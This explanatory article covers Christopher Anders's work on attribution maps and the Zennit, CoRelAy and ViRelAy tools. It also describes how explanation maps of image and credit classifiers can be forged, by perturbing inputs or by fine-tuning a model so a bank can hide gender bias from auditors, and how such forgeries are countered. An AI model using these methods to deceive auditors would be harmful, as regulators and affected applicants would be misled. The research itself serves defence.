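# Christopher J. Anders on manipulable explanations and Clever Hans detection

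## Christopher Anders's career, and how attribution maps are computed

Christopher J. Anders is a computer scientist who works on explainable AI, a branch of machine learning that studies why trained models give the answers they do. Most of these models are deep neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic units called neurons. The strengths of the connections between neurons, called weights, are learned from data. A large network has billions of weights, and nobody can work out by reading them why it classified one photograph as a horse and another as a bird. A common remedy is the attribution map, which gives each pixel of the photograph a score for how much it influenced the answer. Anders and several groups of colleagues used these maps to detect networks that had learned shortcuts from flawed data, and also showed how to forge the maps.

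Anders earned a bachelor's degree (2016) and a master's degree (2018) in computer science at TU Berlin. According to TU Berlin's profile *Dr. Christopher J. Anders*, he worked from November 2018 to June 2024 in the university's Machine Learning Group, led by Klaus-Robert Müller, and at BIFOLD, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data. He completed his doctorate in the Machine Learning Group in 2024. Some of his work in those years was in physics (lattice field theory and quantum computing), but his thesis is about explanation.

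In the BIFOLD interview *How to remove biases from neural networks*, Anders explained that large data sets contain unnoticed biases, that networks pick them up, and that the thesis looks for ways to detect such biases in a network and remove them "without completely retraining the model". The thesis, *Debugging Learning Algorithms* (2024), compares the state of deep learning with the early days of software. Training a network has become routine for practitioners, and Anders argues that they need debugging tools as much as programmers do. In one case, Anders inspected attribution maps by hand for a network trained on video, found signs of a shortcut that pre-processing had introduced, and used the finding to improve the model.

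The interviewer also asked what innovation Anders expected in the next ten years. Anders guessed that it would be a clever architecture or a better optimization algorithm that makes neural networks much more efficient, but said that good predictions are very difficult. Anders gave the example of Go. In 2012, during Anders's first semester at TU Berlin, lecturers told students that a computer might need another 10 to 20 years to beat a professional player. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than four years later.

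In July 2024 Anders moved to Tokyo to join Emtiyaz Khan's team at the RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (RIKEN AIP) as a postdoctoral researcher. RIKEN AIP now lists Anders as a research scientist. Khan's team wants AI systems that learn by adapting quickly and continually, need less data and energy, and work in ways people can understand. Anders's publications since the move include work on both quantum computing and explanation. *Bayesian Parameter Shift Rule in Variational Quantum Eigensolvers* (2025), which Anders co-wrote, is about methods in which an ordinary computer tunes a quantum circuit to search for a physical system's lowest energy. A January 2026 article in *PLOS ONE* describes the explanation software from the Berlin years.

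### From a gradient to an attribution map

An attribution map assigns a score to every input feature, such as a pixel or a word, for a single prediction. For images, the map is usually shown as a heatmap, with warm colours for positive scores and cold colours for negative ones. All the maps discussed here are post-hoc explanations, computed after training for networks that were not trained with explanation in mind.

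The simplest score is the gradient, which measures, for each pixel, how fast the network's output would change if that pixel changed a little. For example, a neuron with inputs 1 and 2 and weights 3 and −1 outputs 3·1 + (−1)·2 = 1, and its gradient is the pair of weights, (3, −1). These numbers measure how sensitive the output is to each input, not each input's share of the output, and they would be the same for any other inputs.

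Multiplying each gradient by its input fixes this for the single neuron. Gradient times input gives (3, −2), which adds up to the output of 1, so each score is a share of the output. But in images, a pixel stored as 0 always scores 0, however much the network depends on that pixel being dark.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gets to a map by another route. Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains* dates the method to 2015 and to a Berlin team under Müller and Wojciech Samek. LRP starts from the output score, calls it "relevance", and hands it backwards through the network one layer at a time until it reaches the input. In the method's basic form each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

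Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ, where zⱼ = Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i in the lower layer, wᵢⱼ is the weight from it to neuron j in the layer above, Rⱼ is the relevance to be passed down from neuron j, and zⱼ is the total input to neuron j. If neuron j has a bias, a constant added to its input, zⱼ includes the bias, which receives a share of the relevance. Apart from the shares assigned to biases, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

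For the small neuron above, with an output relevance of 1, the contributions are 3 and −2 and their total is 1. The inputs therefore receive 3 and −2, the same scores as gradient times input. This match extends beyond the example. Dividing the formula by aᵢ gives Rᵢ/aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (Rⱼ/zⱼ). Most of these networks use rectified linear units, which pass on a positive total unchanged and turn a negative one into 0, so zⱼ equals aⱼ for every active neuron. The ratio of relevance to activation then follows the same recursion down the network as the gradient, and multiplying it by the input gives gradient times input.

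That equivalence is a problem for the basic rule because gradients in deep networks are often noisy and the maps inherit the noise, as Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*. Researchers have therefore devised other rules for distributing relevance. The ε-rule adds a small term to the denominator, which damps weak and contradictory contributions but absorbs some of the relevance. The γ-rule gives positive weights more influence. The αβ-rule handles positive and negative contributions separately and fixes how much each counts. The positive-weights rule ignores negative weights. In the example, only the first input has a positive weight, so it receives all the relevance, and the scores are 1 and 0.

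| Method | Score of input 1 | Score of input 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Gradient times input; basic LRP rule | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| ε-rule, ε = 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Positive-weights rule | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The neuron and its inputs are the same in every row. The basic rule scores the second input as strong evidence against the result, which appears as a blue patch in a heatmap. The positive-weights rule gives that input a score of zero, which leaves the patch empty. Under both rules the scores add up to the output, so that requirement can't be used to choose between them. Anyone who reads an LRP map therefore has to know which rule produced it, and in a deep network a rule has to be chosen at every layer.

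LRP has many alternatives. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. Guided backpropagation passes the gradient back through a rectified unit only where both the gradient and the unit's activation are positive. Other methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. Occlusion covers parts of the image and records how the prediction changes, and LIME fits a small, readable model to the network's behaviour near one input.

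### Zennit, CoRelAy and ViRelAy

The literature on LRP recommends different rules for different kinds of layer. Anders and colleagues thought few people followed this advice because the available software made it hard, so they wrote Zennit, a package for PyTorch, the Python library many researchers use to build neural networks.

Zennit computes attribution maps using PyTorch's gradient computation. During a network's forward pass, PyTorch records each operation and the function that computes its gradient, then runs through these records in reverse when a gradient is requested. Before each layer, Zennit adds a step that does nothing and attaches a callback to it. When the backward pass reaches this step, the callback replaces the gradient with scores from an LRP rule. PyTorch then returns the attribution map where it would normally return the gradient at the input. The rest of PyTorch works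 as usual, so a user can apply SmoothGrad on top to get a smoothed version of LRP with no extra code. According to Zennit's *Getting started*, this method works only if every part of the network, including activation functions, is a PyTorch module.

A "composite" in Zennit specifies which rule applies to each layer. The EpsilonGammaBox composite, which follows the published recommendations, applies the ε-rule to dense layers (where every neuron connects to every neuron below), the γ-rule to convolutional layers (which slide a small filter across the image), and a "box" rule to the first convolutional layer. The box rule takes the lowest and highest possible pixel values.

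Composites alone are not enough, because LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. Suppose a programmer had written the small neuron, 3x₁ − x₂, in two steps, first h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₂, then 3h₁ − 4h₂. For inputs 1 and 2, the output is still 1. But the positive-weights rule now assigns all the relevance to h₁, then divides it between the inputs in the ratio 1 to 2. The scores change from 1 and 0 to ⅓ and ⅔, so the second input now appears more important than the first.

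Zennit's "canonizers" deal with this by temporarily rewriting the network in a standard form before the rules are applied. The most common case is batch normalization, a layer that rescales the activations during training, which a canonizer folds into the neighbouring linear layer. Another canonizer handles residual networks, which add a layer's input back to its output. Zennit can't attach a callback to ordinary addition because it isn't a module, so the canonizer replaces it with a module that does the sum. Rewriting makes the maps consistent across implementations and, in studies that Anders and colleagues cite, measurably better, though the user is still free to choose the rules.

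The second package, CoRelAy, is for people who have thousands of maps and cannot look at each one. A user assembles a pipeline from ready-made steps, such as compressing each map to a few numbers, sorting the maps into clusters and laying them out in two dimensions. CoRelAy stores the result of a step under a fingerprint of its input data and settings, so a user who changes only the number of clusters does not have to wait for the compression to run again. CoRelAy was built for the Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) pipeline, which clusters the attribution maps of many inputs to reveal a model's distinct strategies.

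ViRelAy displays the results in a web browser. Each image is a dot in a two-dimensional plot, coloured by cluster. Users can select dots to see the images, their heatmaps, or the heatmaps laid over grey copies of the images, and can share the selection with a colleague through a link.

Anders and colleagues compared their software with earlier tools, and their verdicts deserve a little caution because they were assessing competitors. They consider iNNvestigate, a package for TensorFlow and Keras, the closest to Zennit. It has the full set of common LRP rules and can assign them to layers, but it has no canonizers and no easy way to add new rules. Captum, for PyTorch, covers many more attribution methods than Zennit, but they found that its only LRP rule was the ε-rule and that it could not assign different rules to different layers. Its visual companion, Captum Insights, shows inputs next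 to their attribution maps but has no view of clusters. Two more packages, TorchRay and DeepExplain, had not been maintained since 2019 and 2020, respectively. They concede that general-purpose tools such as scikit-learn could do the same job as CoRelAy with more programming.

Anders and colleagues also tested whether the software finds a shortcut they had planted. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each class, they trained networks to distinguish it from the class before it, some on clean images and others on data in which half the images of one class had a two-by-two-pixel grey box in the top left corner. At test time they put the box on images of the other class. Every network trained with the box did worse than its clean counterpart, which showed that the networks had learned to rely on it. They then measured how well separated the clusters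 of maps were, expecting a higher value for the networks with the shortcut. The value rose considerably in some of the ten settings but not all, so a user who relied on this measure alone would have missed some of the planted boxes.

Zennit is still under active development, and its current release on the Python Package Index is 1.0.0. Researchers have used the tools on tissue images and on recordings of how patients walk, and one group built another explanation method, Concept Relevance Propagation, directly on Zennit.

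### Clever Hans

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic. In Berlin in the early 1900s, the retired schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten would give Hans a sum, and Hans would tap out the answer with a hoof. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst worked out how Hans did it. Hans did well only when he could see the questioner and the questioner knew the answer. People watching the hoof unknowingly tensed slightly as they waited and relaxed when the count was right, and Hans stopped tapping when they relaxed.

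In machine learning, a Clever Hans is a model that gives right answers for a wrong reason. Anders ties the term to correlations in the training data that have no causal connection with what is being predicted, and adds that the answers are right only within the range of the known data. The problem is easy to miss because developers usually test a network on data from the same source as the training data. If both contain the shortcut, the network gets an excellent test score, just as Hans did well as long as the person asking knew the answer.

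In the best-known example, an image classifier had learned to recognize horses by a copyright notice that many of the horse pictures carried. Anders and colleagues used this known case to demonstrate ViRelAy. The attribution maps for the class "bird" formed one even cloud, while those for "horse" included several small groups separate from the rest. The pictures in each group shared a slightly different version of the notice, and most of the relevance in their heatmaps lay on the lettering at the bottom.

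## Forging an explanation by changing the input

Attribution maps can reveal a Clever Hans only if the maps are reliable. In 2019 a Berlin team that included Anders showed that anyone with access to a network's weights can give a picture almost any map they like by changing its pixels so slightly that a viewer hardly notices. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) opens with a photograph whose forged heatmap spells out "this explanation was manipulated". Other researchers had already found small changes that scramble a map, but this method lets the attacker choose what the map shows.

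### The attack

The attacker starts with an image x and a target map t, which may come from a completely different picture. The altered image x′ has to meet three conditions: the network's output stays almost the same, the new map is close to t, and the change to the pixels is too small to see. To find such an image, Dombrowski and colleagues minimize a loss with two parts:

L = ‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

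Here h(x′) is the attribution map of the altered image and g(x′) is the network's output for it. The first term shrinks as the map approaches the target, the second keeps the output close to the original, and γ sets the balance between them. The loss has no term for the size of the change to the image, but the search starts at the original image and moves in small steps.

Each step requires knowing how the map would change if a pixel changed. For a gradient map, this is the network's second derivative, and in a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs) it is useless. The slope of a ReLU is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so the slope's own rate of change is 0 everywhere except at the kink, where it is undefined. The search would have no direction to follow. During the search, the team therefore replaced each ReLU with a softplus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape:

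softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz))

A larger β makes the curve approximate the ReLU more closely. Raising β from 10 to 100 during the search gave slightly better forgeries. The team then tested the finished image on the original ReLU network, so the forgeries do not depend on the substitution.

They attacked six explanation methods: gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP (mostly with the positive-weights rule) and pattern attribution, which multiplies the weights by learned patterns during the backward pass. They tested each method on 100 random images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, using the pretrained network VGG-16. The target for each image was the explanation map of a second random image. In one example, they altered a picture of a dog so that all six methods gave it the map of a cat. The forged maps closely resembled their targets,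 every image kept its classification, and the median change in the output was on the order of 0.001. Gradient maps were about as easy to forge on three other architectures.

### Kinks and curvature

A network with two inputs is enough to show the cause. Take g = relu(x₁) + relu(x₂) and set x₂ to 1. Moving x₁ from 0.01 to −0.01 lowers the output only from 1.01 to 1, but the gradient jumps from (1, 1) to (0, 1), so an explanation based on it goes from weighting both inputs equally to giving x₁ no weight. If x₂ rises by 0.01 at the same time, the output stays at 1.01 and the gradient still jumps.

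All the inputs that give an output of 1.01 form a line. It runs diagonally where both inputs are positive and turns sharply where x₁ reaches 0. The gradient is always perpendicular to this line, so it changes direction abruptly at the corner. In an image classifier, the line becomes a surface with one fewer dimension than the image has pixel values, and with a great many corners. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains the jumps by noting that the prediction is piecewise linear and the attribution piecewise constant. Strictly, that describes the gradient. Gradient times input also varies within a piece, though it makes the same jumps.

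A softplus rounds the corner off. The table gives the first entry of the gradient before and after the same move.

| Unit | x₁ = 0.01 | x₁ = −0.01 | Change | Largest possible change (β/4 × 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.5025 | 0.4975 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.462 | 0.5 |
| ReLU | 1 | 0 | 1 | no limit |

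The last column follows from the fact that the slope of a softplus never changes faster than β/4 per unit of input. Dombrowski and colleagues proved a similar limit for whole networks of softplus units. If p and q are two nearby inputs with the same output, and the gradient does not vanish around them, then

‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ β · C · d(p, q)

where h is the gradient rescaled to length 1, C is a constant that depends on the weights, and d is the distance from p to q along the surface of equal output. That distance can be much greater than the straight-line distance if the surface is strongly curved, which is why two images that look identical can have very different maps. The proof covers only gradient maps. The attack on LRP worked too, and the team expected a similar theorem to hold there, but left it to future work.

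### Smoothing the explanation

Because a smaller β lowers the limit, the team proposed "β-smoothing". The user keeps the ReLU network for predictions but computes the map on a copy in which every ReLU is replaced by a softplus with a small β. A β of about 1 worked well. On forged images, lowering β restored the original map for every method they considered.

Averaging over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, has much the same effect. With enough noise around x₁ = 0.01, about half the copies land on each side of the kink, and the average slope is close to 0.5, as it is for a softplus. For a one-layer network, the team proved that β-smoothing equals SmoothGrad with infinitely many copies and a particular bell-shaped noise. β-smoothing needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs both for each copy and typically uses 10 to 50 copies.

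An attacker who knows about the smoothing can aim at the smoothed map directly. The team tested this with 100 targeted attacks on gradient and LRP maps. Both kinds of smoothing made forgery harder without ruling it out. The forged maps stayed further from their targets than without smoothing, and the changes to the images were about as visible or slightly more so.

A more serious doubt is whether the smoothed map still explains the original network. At β = 1, a softplus returns 0.69 for an input of 0, where a ReLU returns 0. This excess accumulates with depth. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) show in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* that n softplus units in a row turn an input of 0 into log(n + 1)/β. There was an early sign of this problem in the 2019 experiments. For one architecture, DenseNet-121, the search had to start at β = 30 because at lower values the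 softplus network's map no longer resembled the original.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, measured how the swap affects accuracy. When they replaced the units of a trained ResNet-50, its accuracy on ten classes of photographs fell from 77% to 10%. A vision transformer's accuracy fell only from 67% to 59%. β-smoothing would leave the user's predictions unaffected, but the ResNet's map would describe a network that does no better than chance. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue more broadly that smoothing an explanation through a surrogate model reduces its faithfulness, and they define and measure the resulting "explanation gap".

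### Smoothing the network

*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) gets around this problem by training a smooth network from the start, so that the same network makes the predictions and supplies the maps. One motivation was credit decisions, where an applicant could alter the input so that the map points to a forbidden feature, and then contest the result.

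Their analysis uses the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which records how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each pixel changes. Adding up the Hessian's effect along a path from x to x′ gives the total change in the gradient, so

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ H* · L

where H* is an upper limit on the size of the Hessian and L is the length of the path. Unlike the 2019 bound, this one still holds if the output shifts a little on the way. The Hessian is in turn limited by the weights and the activation function. For a single softplus unit with weights w, its size is at most ‖w‖² · β/4, and in deeper networks the weight norms of the layers multiply.

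This suggests three changes to training: using weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step; replacing the ReLUs with small-β softplus units from the start; and adding a penalty on the Hessian to the training loss. Computing the whole Hessian would take one backward pass per pixel, so the team estimated its size from its effect on a random vector. One vector per image gave an error of only about 6%. The softplus bound is infinite for ReLU networks, but the team proved another bound that depends on the weights and the number of kinks on the path, so weight decay should help there as well.

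They tested the remedies on CIFAR-10 by adding Gaussian noise to each test image and correlating the maps before and after. At a noise level of 0.025 (the standard deviation as a share of the input range), the three remedies together raised the average correlation for gradient maps from 0.32 to 0.73. For LRP, which was much steadier to begin with, it rose from 0.91 to 0.98. The team's full results also show what each remedy contributed to the gradient maps:

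| Training | Accuracy | Correlation of gradient maps |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 85.75% | 0.32 |
| Weight decay | 88.63% | 0.45 |
| Weight decay and softplus (β = 10) | 88.84% | 0.49 |
| The same with a weak Hessian penalty (10⁻⁶) | 88.24% | 0.73 |
| The same with a stronger penalty (10⁻⁴) | 86.54% | 0.88 |
| The same with a very strong penalty (10⁻²) | 82.72% | 0.90 |

The robust network is more accurate than the original because of weight decay. The Hessian penalty accounts for most of the steadiness of the explanations, but it lowers accuracy, slightly at first and then sharply. In the last step in the table, accuracy falls by almost four points while correlation rises by only 0.02.

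A network can also lower a Hessian penalty just by scaling down its output. Halving the output halves the Hessian, but the heatmap looks the same once rescaled. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide the Hessian's size by the gradient's. By this measure, softplus with weight decay still works well, cutting the curvature of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 from 271 to 70 with no loss of accuracy. Their own method reached about the same curvature but took 60% longer to train.

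However, Dombrowski and colleagues tested their defence only with random noise, which is a weak test of resistance to forgery. Their appendices add two more kinds of noise but no targeted attack. Srinivas and colleagues also used random noise to test the stability of gradients. An attacker looks for the direction in which the map changes most, and random noise in thousands of dimensions will almost never hit it. LRP maps had a correlation of 0.91 under noise even without any defence, yet the 2019 attack forged LRP maps on undefended networks, including one trained on CIFAR-10. The Hessian bound applies to attacks on gradient maps, but it needs a limit that holds along the whole path, and the penalty acts only at the training images. The 2020 results show that the maps became less noisy, but not how well they resist an attacker.

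### The defences under attack

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, attacked all three remedies and argued that curvature is only part of the problem. People look at the few highest-scoring features. A tiny change to the input can swap two features that score 0.50 and 0.49, however smooth the network is, whereas features that score 0.9 and 0.1 will keep their order despite considerable curvature. Chen and colleagues proved that the average gap between two features, over small changes to the input, is at least the original gap minus a term that grows with the Hessian. Their training method, R2ET, therefore rewards large gaps between the top features and the rest, and also penalizes the Hessian.

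Their main attack tries to push features out of the top-ranked group. The table gives the percentage of features that stayed in it. The group has 50 features for CIFAR-10 and ADHD (a set of graphs), and 8 for COMPAS and Bank (tables of personal data).

| Training | CIFAR-10 | ADHD | COMPAS | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.5 | 45.5 | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| Weight decay | 64.2 | 47.6 | 87.7 | 82.4 |
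| Softplus | 67.2 | 42.5 | 99.5 | 95.4 |
| Estimated Hessian penalty | 77.1 | 58.2 | 82.6 | 78.4 |
| R2ET, gaps only | 67.3 | 60.7 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| R2ET | 75.0 | 71.6 | 92.0 | 80.4 |

Weight decay, which had raised the correlation under noise, did not help against the attack on CIFAR-10. The Hessian penalty helped there but reduced robustness on COMPAS and Bank. These results support the claim that curvature alone does not determine how well an explanation resists attack. They do not show that gaps always matter more, because on COMPAS softplus alone, which does nothing to widen gaps, beat every version of R2ET. On CIFAR-10, the version in the table that rewards gaps without a Hessian penalty scored 67.3, barely better than no defence, but one that compares fewer pairs of features scored 77.7. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that R2ET is not always the best method. Their attack also has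 a looser goal than the one from 2019, so the table does not measure how often an attacker could still give an image of a dog the explanation map of a cat.

Smoothing did better in the 2026 experiments by Mehrpanah and colleagues. They searched for the small input change that turns the gradient map furthest from its original direction, and measured the distance between the two maps after scaling both to length 1. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the average distance was 0.61, or an angle of about 35 degrees. Training with softplus from the start reduced it to 0.10, or about 6 degrees, but lowered accuracy from 77% to 75%.

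A high learning rate did just as well, also reaching 0.10, with an accuracy of 83% and no extra computation. Large training steps keep the network from settling in narrow valleys of the loss, so it can settle only where the loss is fairly flat with respect to the weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved, under idealized assumptions, that this flatness carries over to the inputs. They trained their networks from scratch on a small data set, and it is still unknown whether the effect holds for large pretrained models.

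The curvature account applies to only some of the explanation maps used for transformers. Vision transformers normally have smooth activation functions already, so switching to softplus does little for them. Many users also look at attention weights instead of gradients. These weights set how much each patch of the image draws on the others, and the softmax function makes them add up to 1. With a high learning rate, attention tends to concentrate on a few patches, and a small change to the image can then shift most of it elsewhere. In the 2026 experiments, the gains for gradient maps often did not carry over to attention maps. Removing the softmax normalization restored the gains with some activation functions, but a network altered in this way cannot reuse pretrained weights.

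## Forging an explanation by changing the model

An attacker who alters inputs has to forge each attribution map separately, but a model's owner can alter the model once so that ordinary inputs produce misleading maps. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved that such an altered model exists for practically any classifier. It produces the same outputs as the original on all real data, but its maps can show almost anything the owner wants. A bank could reject loan applicants because of their gender and give them explanations that mention only their finances.

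### Fairwashing before 2020

The word "fairwashing" comes from *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019), which uses it to mean creating a false impression that a model respects ethical values. The paper's method leaves the unfair model unchanged and searches for a short list of if-then rules that reproduces most of the model's decisions but treats, say, men and women more equally. A company can then present these rules as an explanation of the model.

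In a follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) measured how closely such substitutes can match a model's decisions. Explanations less than half as unfair as the model still matched more than 92% of its decisions on income data, and more than 81% on data about criminal reoffending. They matched decisions about new people about as well as decisions about the people the attacker had built them for, so an auditor can't expose the trick by checking the match on new people alone.

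In this scheme the explanation is a separate model. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) changed the deployed model instead in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, which Anders and colleagues credit as their crucial inspiration. Heo and colleagues imagined a developer who finds that an income predictor relies on race and sex. Rather than fix the predictor, the developer retrains it slightly so that its explanation maps no longer show regulators this reliance.

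Their training loss is the usual classification loss plus a penalty on the explanation map. Depending on the penalty, the relevance moved to the border of the image, away from the pixels that had scored highest, or onto the wrong object. In composite pictures of elephants and fire trucks, they tried to swap the maps for the two classes. When they targeted LRP maps, the swap worked on about 95% of test pictures for VGG-19 and on none for DenseNet-121. Accuracy on ImageNet typically fell by around two percentage points.

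Heo and colleagues checked whether retraining had changed what one of their models relied on, which would have made the new maps correct. They disturbed pixels in order of relevance and measured how much the prediction deteriorated. Following the original map's order hurt the retrained model about as much as the original one, while following the forged map's order did less damage than a random order, so the retrained model was evidently still using the same evidence as before.

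### What training leaves open

Heo and colleagues had shown that changing a model can manipulate its explanations. Anders and colleagues explained why this works, and their explanation depends little on the curvature that makes input manipulation possible.

A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space with 784 dimensions. Most points in that space look like static. Pictures of shoes lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold, and moving along it turns one plausible shoe into another, such as one with a higher heel. Training adjusts the model's output only at points on this surface. With enough examples, this determines how the output changes along the surface, but not how it changes in directions that lead off it. If the manifold has 30 dimensions, the figure Anders and colleagues used for a collection of clothing pictures, training leaves the gradient's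 components in the other 754 directions undetermined.

The theorem makes this precise. Let g be a classifier whose derivatives are bounded, and let the data lie on a surface of dimension d in a space of dimension D. For any target map t there is another classifier g̃ such that, at every point x of the surface,

g̃(x) = g(x) and (1/D) · Σᵢ (hᵢ(x) − tᵢ(x))² ≤ d/D

where h is the attribution map of g̃, and both maps are scaled so that their entries lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

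The construction of g̃ starts with coordinates near a point of the surface, chosen so that the first d run along it and the others, uᵢ, measure the distance from it. Near that point, g̃ = g + Σ tᵢuᵢ, where g is evaluated on the surface and tᵢ is the slope the forger wants in direction i. Every uᵢ is 0 on the surface, so g̃ and g have the same outputs there, but g̃ has slope tᵢ in direction i. A standard technique from differential geometry blends these local pieces into one smooth function. Only the d directions along the surface can contribute error, at most 1 each, so the average error over all D directions is at most d/D. For the clothing pictures this bound is 30/784, or about 0.04.

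Anders and colleagues proved the result for the gradient, gradient times input and LRP with the ε-rule. The proof assumes that the data lie exactly on a low-dimensional surface, whereas real measurements are noisy and lie only near one. The proof shows that a suitable function exists, but it does not show that a network of a given size can represent that function or that training will find it.

The bound is also an average, so it is weaker than it looks. A map with 0.5 at 100 of the 784 pixels and 0 elsewhere differs from a blank map by only 0.032 on this measure. The bound alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a small drawing will show up in the forged map, and only experiments can test whether it does.

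### A loan decision

In a small example, a bank scores applicants with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. Gender is coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, and income is at most 1. The weights are 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income, so the model discriminates heavily against women, and this is visible in its gradient.

To hide it, the bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, assuming that everyone pays 40% of income. Then 0.4 times income, minus taxes, is zero for every applicant, so the bank can add any multiple of this quantity to the score without changing any decisions. Anders and colleagues use a multiple of 1000. The table shows the result for a man with an income of 0.5, who pays 0.2 in taxes.

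| | Gender | Income | Taxes | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| Manipulated weights | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 | |
| Gradient times input, original | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Gradient times input, manipulated | 0.9 | 200.05 | −200 | 0.95 |

If each map's entries are rescaled so that their absolute values add up to 1, gender's share drops from 95% to 0.2%, too small to see in a bar chart.

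The gender score is still 0.9, but the bank has made other scores large enough to obscure it. The theorem's guarantee is weak here because the applicants fill two of three dimensions, so the bound is 2/3. To lower the gender score, the bank would need another feature tied to gender.

The new map also describes the function correctly. If an applicant's income rose while their taxes stayed the same, the manipulated score would increase sharply. The map misleads because no such applicant exists. The attack works because an attribution map describes a function on all possible inputs, while its reader wants to know about real ones.

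In this example, even a small deviation from the manifold can change the manipulated score a lot. If this man had paid 0.199 in taxes instead of 0.2, his score would rise from 0.95 to 1.95. With real tax records, the bank would have to use a much smaller multiplier or find an exact redundancy, such as the same income stated per month and per year. Anders and colleagues call the example oversimplified. They tested it on synthetic applicants because the licences of the two credit data sets they had used first did not allow them to publish the results.

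Smoothing would not help here. Both models are linear before the final conversion to a probability, so each has a constant gradient and zero curvature.

### The number 42

Such a direct construction is not possible for real networks and curved manifolds, so Anders and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the network. They used nearly the same two-part loss as the 2019 attack on inputs, but changed the weights instead of the images.

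They used three standard sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. The target for every image was a picture of the number 42. They attacked gradient maps, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP, mainly with the positive-weights rule. In all cases the manipulated network's maps showed the 42, for both training and test images. The structural similarity between the forged map and the target was around 0.8, where 1 means the two are identical.

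The outputs barely changed, and Anders and colleagues put the change in accuracy at about 0.2 percent. That fits MNIST and FashionMNIST, where the largest drops were 0.13 and 0.24 percentage points, but on CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 0.9 points, from 92.5%. So the attack slightly reduces accuracy in practice, unlike in the theorem, though an auditor who had never seen the original network would have no reason to find 91.5% suspicious.

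### Projecting the map back onto the data

If the forgery lies in the directions that lead off the manifold, it can be removed by projecting the explanation map onto the tangent space, the flat space that touches the manifold at a given point. Anders and colleagues call the result a tangent-space-projected explanation. It keeps only the part of the gradient that lies in the tangent space, and this part is the same for any two models that agree everywhere on the manifold.

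In the loan example, the only direction off the manifold is (0, 0.4, −1). Removing it from either model's gradient leaves about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034). Gender dominates again, and the two models' explanations are now indistinguishable. Multiplying by the man's features gives 0.9, 0.043 and 0.007, which still add up to 0.95.

The projected map gives some credit to taxes, which the original model ignored. This is unavoidable because income and taxes carry the same information for real applicants. How the credit splits between them depends on the units. If the bank had recorded taxes in units a tenth as large, about 94% of the financial share would go to taxes. The projection can show that gender matters and finances hardly do, but not which financial figure the model uses.

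For images, the manifold is unknown, so the tangent space has to be estimated from data. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues took each image's nearest neighbours in the training set and fitted a 30-dimensional flat surface to them. They chose 30 dimensions by checking how well the surface could reconstruct the images.

Estimating the tangent space from nearest neighbours failed on CIFAR-10, where a photograph's nearest neighbours are often pictures of something else. Anders and his colleagues instead trained an autoencoder for each class, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. Small changes to the code produce small, plausible changes to the image, and the directions in which the image changed most served as the tangent space. The procedure took about 48 hours on four GPUs. They describe doing the same for ImageNet as expensive and challenging.

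After projection, the maps of the original and manipulated networks looked alike, and they were less noisy than ordinary maps. Anders and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the projection, by training networks to forge the projected maps directly. The target showed far less clearly than in ordinary maps, even when they more than doubled the weight on the forgery. In theory it should not appear at all. It probably still did because the two networks agree only approximately on real images and the tangent space is an estimate.

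A further difficulty in an audit is that estimating the manifold requires data, and often only the company under audit has enough of it.

### Explanations as evidence in an audit

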